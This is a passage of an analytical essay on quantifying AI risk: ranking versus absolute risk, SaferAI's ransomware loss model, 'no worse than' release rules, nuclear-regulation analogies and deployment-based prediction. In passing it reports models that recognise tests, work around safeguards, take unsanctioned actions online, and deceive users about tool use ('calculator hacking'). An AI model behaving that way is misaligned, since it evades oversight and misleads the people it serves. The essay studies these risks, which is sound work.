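Relying on large differences is the most practical safeguard against specific errors. In the first sandbox test, Mythos 5's rate was nearly 13 times that of Mythos 5.2, and Opus 5.5's was 1.06 times that of Mythos 5.2. A specific error of 10% could reverse the ranking of Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 but would hardly affect the comparison with Mythos 5. A buyer can reasonably reject a model that does ten times worse than its rivals on two independent tests, and should treat models within a factor of 1.5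 as tied unless there is evidence that the specific errors are small. Even a tenfold gap isn't conclusive if one model recognizes far more tests than the other, since recognizing 90% of tests can hide a tenfold difference.

Tests built from real use are the best answer to evaluation awareness. A developer can collect tasks that customers gave an earlier model, remove personal details and run two new models on them. The tasks don't look like tests because nobody wrote them as tests. But ordinary tasks rarely lead a model to do anything dangerous. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs checked. Distinguishing a model with a rate of 0.01% from one with a rate of 0.02% would take about 235,000 tasks per model. A test that used only the riskiest real tasks would need fewer, but whoever chose them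 would again be deciding what the test looks like.

Realistic tests of agents can also do real harm. Mythos 5 had a real internet connection in AISI's test, so its unsanctioned actions affected real people and organizations. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests. Anthropic ran Siren's weakened sandboxes inside a stronger one and used simulated internet services. This protects the public, but any flaw in the simulation is another clue that the model is being tested.

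## AI decisions that need an absolute level of risk

A customer choosing between two AI models mainly needs to know which is safer, but a developer deciding whether to release them needs to know how dangerous the safer one is. Suppose three models have a 10%, 3% and 1% chance of contributing to a disaster in a year of use. A perfect test would rank the 1% model safest, but that risk may still be far too high. If all three chances were a thousand times smaller, the ranking would be the same and all three models might be acceptable.

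Total harm also depends on how much people use a model. A model that causes half as many incidents per conversation as its predecessor will cause 50% more incidents in total if people have three times as many conversations with it.

### Incident response and insurance

The number of people to keep ready for AI incidents, like the number of spare parts to stock, depends on how many incidents occur, not on which model causes fewer. Suppose each serious incident occupies one response team for a week, and a developer expects an average of two incidents a week. Five teams would be enough in 98% of weeks. If the true average is six, five teams would be enough in only 45% of weeks, and the developer would need ten teams to cover 95%.

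An insurer also needs to know the absolute level of risk. Suppose it covers 1,000 companies that use AI agents, expects 0.2% of them to have a serious incident each year, and pays $500,000 per incident. It expects $1 million in claims a year, or $1,000 per company. If the true rate is 1%, claims will average $5 million, and an insurer charging $1,500 per company will lose about $3.5 million a year. Ranking the companies by risk would help the insurer charge riskier ones more, but it would still lose money overall if it based its total premiums on the 0.2% estimate. Even knowing the true average rate may not be enough, because a flaw in one widely used model could cause hundreds of claims in the same week.

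Deciding whether to release a model is more like proving that equipment meets a contract requirement than comparing designs, because someone has to compare the risk with a limit. Developers usually avoid estimating that risk. Their frameworks typically require certain safeguards if a test finds a certain dangerous capability. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) object in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that this approach can't show how much the safeguards reduce the risk, or whether they are sufficient.

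### A risk model for ransomware

Murray and several of the other researchers work at SaferAI, an organization that studies AI risk management. They built models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model estimates the expected loss in dollars:

annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

The model they published in the most detail covers gangs of about ten people who break into small and medium-sized companies, steal their data, encrypt their files and demand a ransom. The researchers began with a baseline in which AI gives the attackers no meaningful help.

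Nobody publishes a count of such gangs, so the researchers inferred one. They estimated that about 700 groups and individuals attack with ransomware from specialist suppliers, and that 200 of these are gangs of the right size. They assumed that 40% of the 200 attack companies of this size, 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of those get in through a software vulnerability. That leaves about ten gangs, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

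The number of attempts per year was also hard to estimate. An estimate based on the gang's working time gave 150, one based on past successes gave 350, and one based on how often a gang needs to succeed to stay motivated gave 400. The researchers chose 200, with a range of 75 to 500.

The chance of success is estimated by splitting the attack into steps that all have to work. The low and high values are the 5th and 95th percentiles.

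| Step | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break in | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Run malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Explore the network | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Spread to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Collect data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Keep control of the malware | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Send the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypt the files | 60% | 80% | 90% |
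| Get the victim to pay | 15% | 30% | 50% |

Multiplying the most likely values gives a 1.9% chance that an attempt ends in a ransom payment. Ten gangs making 200 attempts each would then collect about 38 ransoms a year. If the errors in the inputs are independent and roughly normal on a log scale, the 90% range is about 3 to 460 ransoms. This range doesn't yet include uncertainty about the damage or the effect of AI.

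To add AI, the researchers used test tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real vulnerabilities from programs that pay people to find them. They ordered the tasks by difficulty, selected five from each set, and asked cybersecurity experts how each input would change if attackers had an AI that could solve every task up to a given difficulty.

Nine of the 43 experts approached for the study took part. Each had to make 50 estimates for this one model, giving a best guess, a low value, a high value and their confidence in the range. The experts discussed their answers in a workshop and then revised them. They disagreed much more about numbers of attackers, attempts and dollars than about probabilities, and this disagreement grew as the tasks got harder. One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline without AI, apparently because they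 had overlooked the baseline.

A simulation then combined the answers by repeatedly picking an expert at random, drawing a value for every input from that expert's ranges and multiplying the values. The resulting spread of possible annual losses reflects how unsure the experts were and how much they disagreed, but it wouldn't show a mistake they all made.

For the other eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts. On the ransomware model that human experts also assessed, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. The human experts predicted a much larger increase in total risk than Claude did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

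### What the ransomware numbers can support

Murray and colleagues found that the best AI of late 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine models. They eventually want such estimates to inform release decisions and help regulators set limits in terms of expected harm. For now, much like the handbook's defenders, they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions but consider the results useful for "relative and directional analysis such as risk prioritization".

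The defense has the same weakness here, because Claude's errors differ between kinds of input. Suppose AI triples the number of attacks in one scenario and doubles the chance of success in another. If Claude's estimates of quantities are 50% too low but its probabilities are right, it will predict a factor of 1.5 for the first scenario and 2 for the second, and rank them in the wrong order.

Some of the model's results may come from the method itself. AI appeared to reduce the expected loss in the espionage model and in the model of ransomware attacks on large companies. Claude reasoned that current tools could slow skilled attackers down, but its ranges were also narrower than the baseline's. A small chance of a huge loss can make up much of an average, so narrower ranges can lower the expected loss even if AI doesn't make attackers any less effective.

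The model also leaves out much of what a release decision depends on. It assumes that attackers can get around all of an AI's safeguards, and it doesn't include improvements in defense. The nine scenarios cover only some cybercrime, so adding them up doesn't give the full effect of releasing an AI model. The experts gave ranges for average harm, which are a poor basis for estimating the chance of an extreme event.

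The link between test scores and real attacks is probably the weakest part. There are no data on how much an attacker's chance of breaking in rises when an AI can solve a harder puzzle, so that estimate is entirely a matter of judgment. An earlier SaferAI paper, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), argues that relying on judgment is unavoidable at first because many AI risks have no precedent, and that US nuclear regulators also use expert estimates. But *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), a companion to the cyber study, concedes that quantitative estimates are "not always feasible or appropriate".

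Critics of MIL-HDBK-217 complained mainly that it ignored how parts fail. That complaint applies less to this model, which lays out the attack step by step, much as physics-of-failure analysis lays out how a solder joint fails. An expert who thinks attackers break in 30% of the time instead of 60% can change that value and see the result.

### "No worse than" rules and a drifting baseline

A developer can avoid estimating a model's absolute risk by comparing it with models already available and releasing it if it is no more dangerous. This makes some sense for deliberate misuse, because withholding the new one won't prevent much crime if criminals can already get equally good help from another company's model.

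The argument is much weaker for accidents. When an AI agent deletes a customer's files, the customer loses them even if a rival's agent would have done the same. If a new model brings in new users instead of replacing an existing model, it adds to the total number of accidents, even if it is as safe as the others.

The rule also assumes that the existing models are safe enough. Even if the first one was, the risk can grow with each generation without any single step looking alarming. If each generation may be up to 20% riskier than the one before, the risk could be about 6 times the original after 10 generations (1.2^10) and about 38 times after 20.

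A rule that allows no increase can still let risk drift in the same way if the tests miss small increases. Suppose a model's rate of unsafe behavior rises by 20%, from 3.1% to 3.7%. A test with 1,800 independent scenarios per model would find a statistically significant difference less than one time in five. A developer who treats "no significant difference" as "no worse" would usually approve the release.

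Comparing every model with the original makes the drift visible. If each generation were 20% riskier than the last, the fourth new one would be about twice as risky as the original. SaferAI's baseline without AI serves a similar purpose because it doesn't change when a new model comes out. But a fixed comparison still needs a limit on absolute risk, since a model six times as risky as a very safe one may be acceptable. The same rate of unsafe behavior can also become more dangerous if newer models can do more damage.

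The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI combines relative and absolute rules. The European Commission says the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains that these companies must weigh the risks against predetermined criteria for how much overall risk is acceptable for release. That is an absolute judgment, although the criteria needn't be numerical.

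Under the relative rule, developers can skip parts of the process for some models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a developer doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, says a developer can also skip independent outside evaluation by showing that its model is similarly safe to one already shown to comply. The comparison uses test scores and characteristics such as the model's architecture. Developers usually have this information only about their own models, so most comparisons will probably be between successive models from one company.

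If a model that skipped outside evaluation can serve as the reference for the next comparison, small increases in risk could accumulate over several generations before an outsider checks. Allowing only fully evaluated models to serve as references would prevent that.

### How US nuclear regulators handle small increases

US nuclear regulation offers a way to use relative numbers without letting the total drift. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), also known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, covers plant owners who want to change a reactor's design or operation. The owner calculates how much the change would raise the frequency of damage to the reactor core. The Commission's response depends on the size of the increase:

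| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor per year | Commission's response |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers the change without requiring a calculation of the total |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the total is reasonably shown to be below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

The guide has a second set of limits, ten times stricter, for large early releases of radioactive material. All the limits come from a safety goal that nuclear power should add only about 0.1% to the other risks people face.

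The guide partly agrees with the handbook's defenders. It says that an owner who only has to calculate a change in risk should face fewer uncertainties in the risk model, because the change affects only part of the model. But the guide also limits the total risk. Under a rule that limited only each change, an owner could keep adding risk indefinitely. Suppose a reactor starts at 5 in 100,000 and each change adds 0.9 in 100,000. Five changes would bring the total to 9.5 in 100,000, and a sixth would put it over the limit.

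A hundred increases of just under 1 in 1,000,000 would add up to almost 1 in 10,000, so the Commission asks owners to track the cumulative effect. If there are signs that a plant's total risk is already well above 1 in 10,000, the Commission wants the owner to look for ways to reduce the risk instead of raising it.

The Commission doesn't rely on the calculated number alone. It describes its limits as approximate and also requires safety margins, several layers of protection and monitoring after the change. It acknowledges that the calculations leave out some factors, such as how well an organization performs. When the results are uncertain, it expects owners to introduce a change slowly or in phases.

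AI developers could copy this structure, but they couldn't yet fill in the numbers because they have no agreed equivalent of core damage and no agreed limit. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes a framework for setting AI risk thresholds alongside SaferAI's method, so researchers are working on both parts. Until then, a developer could at least record how each release compares with a fixed reference model.

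### Calibrating AI numbers with deployment data

Economou corrected handbook predictions with the field record of an earlier product. AI developers can correct their predictions of common problems in a similar way, because a popular model produces far more data in a week than most military radios do in their service lives.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a way to predict how often a new OpenAI model would misbehave after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the last reply and had the new model write its own. An AI grader then counted how often the new replies contained any of 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. After the release, the same grader examined real conversations with the new model.

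The predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. They were furthest off for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4 and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. A company that sized its response team from that prediction would have had too few people to handle the cases.

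Assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. An earlier model's record is therefore a good guide as long as rates change little, but developers most need warning of large changes.

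Correcting the next prediction with the last error could also make it less accurate. Williams and colleagues think their largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product. If the two had matched perfectly, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about a factor of 2.5. They have since fixed what they suspect was the main difference, so multiplying the next prediction for calculator hacking by 21 would probably make it far too high.

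The predictions were more reliable about whether a rate would rise or fall. They were right 84% of the time when the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Outsiders can get some of this benefit from public data. When the researchers used old public conversations instead of recent private ones, 64% of their predictions about which of two models would do better were correct, and the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

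These results show how well the simulation predicts the rate the grader will measure, which may differ from the true rate. The main study also left out business customers and coding agents, whose mistakes may do more damage than a bad reply in a chat.

### Catastrophes leave too little data

The same method can't measure very rare failures. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of including one. Real use would eventually reveal the failure, but only after it had happened to someone. Williams and colleagues suggest simulating more of the risky conversations and then correcting the estimate for their overrepresentation. This correction won't help if a new model can do things that never came up in the old conversations.

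No one can wait long enough for data to establish the risk of a catastrophe that affects a whole country. Showing with 90% confidence that such an event happens less than once in 1,000 years would take about 2,300 years without one. If developers replace their models every six months, that record would span about 4,600 models. Replacement may be even faster, since the study covered four ChatGPT releases in about eight months. Running millions of copies at once doesn't solve the problem, because they share the same flaws and a change in the world could trigger those flaws in all of them at once.

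Developers can still collect data on the steps that lead to a catastrophe. Reactor analysts collect equipment failure rates instead of waiting for a core to melt. For AI, the data could include how often a model tries to get around a restriction and how often a monitor detects the attempt. The EU code requires companies to report serious incidents, within two days if they affect critical infrastructure, which should produce some relevant records.

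Combining the steps is harder than measuring them. Suppose a catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail, and each fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail one time in a million. But if one in ten failures of the first safeguard also disables the other two, all three fail one time in a thousand. A developer who measured each safeguard perfectly but assumed independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of a thousand. Models that recognize tests can make the error larger, because the safeguards may look more reliable in testing than in use.

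### Using rough numbers anyway

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which describes SaferAI's general approach, calls quantitative modeling of AI risk "still in its infancy". The best argument for publishing numbers this early is that other people can find mistakes in them. In the ransomware model, for example, each gang makes 200 attempts a year with a 1.9% chance of payment, which works out to about four ransoms. But one of the estimates behind the 200 attempts was based on a gang needing about twelve ransoms a year to keep going. At least one of these numbers is probably wrong, and readers couldn't have found the conflict if the report had only called the risk "high".

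Rough numbers also help analysts see where better information would be most useful. In the ransomware baseline, more than half of the uncertainty about the number of ransoms comes from not knowing how many gangs there are. Police records might reduce that uncertainty more than another round of expert estimates about how gangs explore a network. The main source of uncertainty can depend on what the model includes, though. Murray and colleagues found that no single factor dominated once they included damage and the effect of AI.

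An inaccurate estimate can still settle an absolute question if it is far enough from the limit. Suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most $100 million a year in expected losses, and estimates could be off by a factor of 12 in either direction. A model estimated to add $5 million would pass, since the true figure is unlikely to be above $60 million. A model estimated to add $2 billion would fail, since even a twelfth of that is about $167 million. An estimate of $50 million would not settle the question, and the developer would have to gather more evidence, add safeguards or start with a small group of users.

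The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly asks for more detailed analysis the closer a result is to its limits. For AI, this approach depends on estimating the error range honestly, but a developer that wants to release its model has the same incentive to choose favorable assumptions as a supplier trying to meet a required MTBF. The factor of 12 is a guess based on the researchers' own ranges for one kind of crime. For a catastrophe with no precedent, the range could be so wide that almost no estimate would be clearly below the limit.
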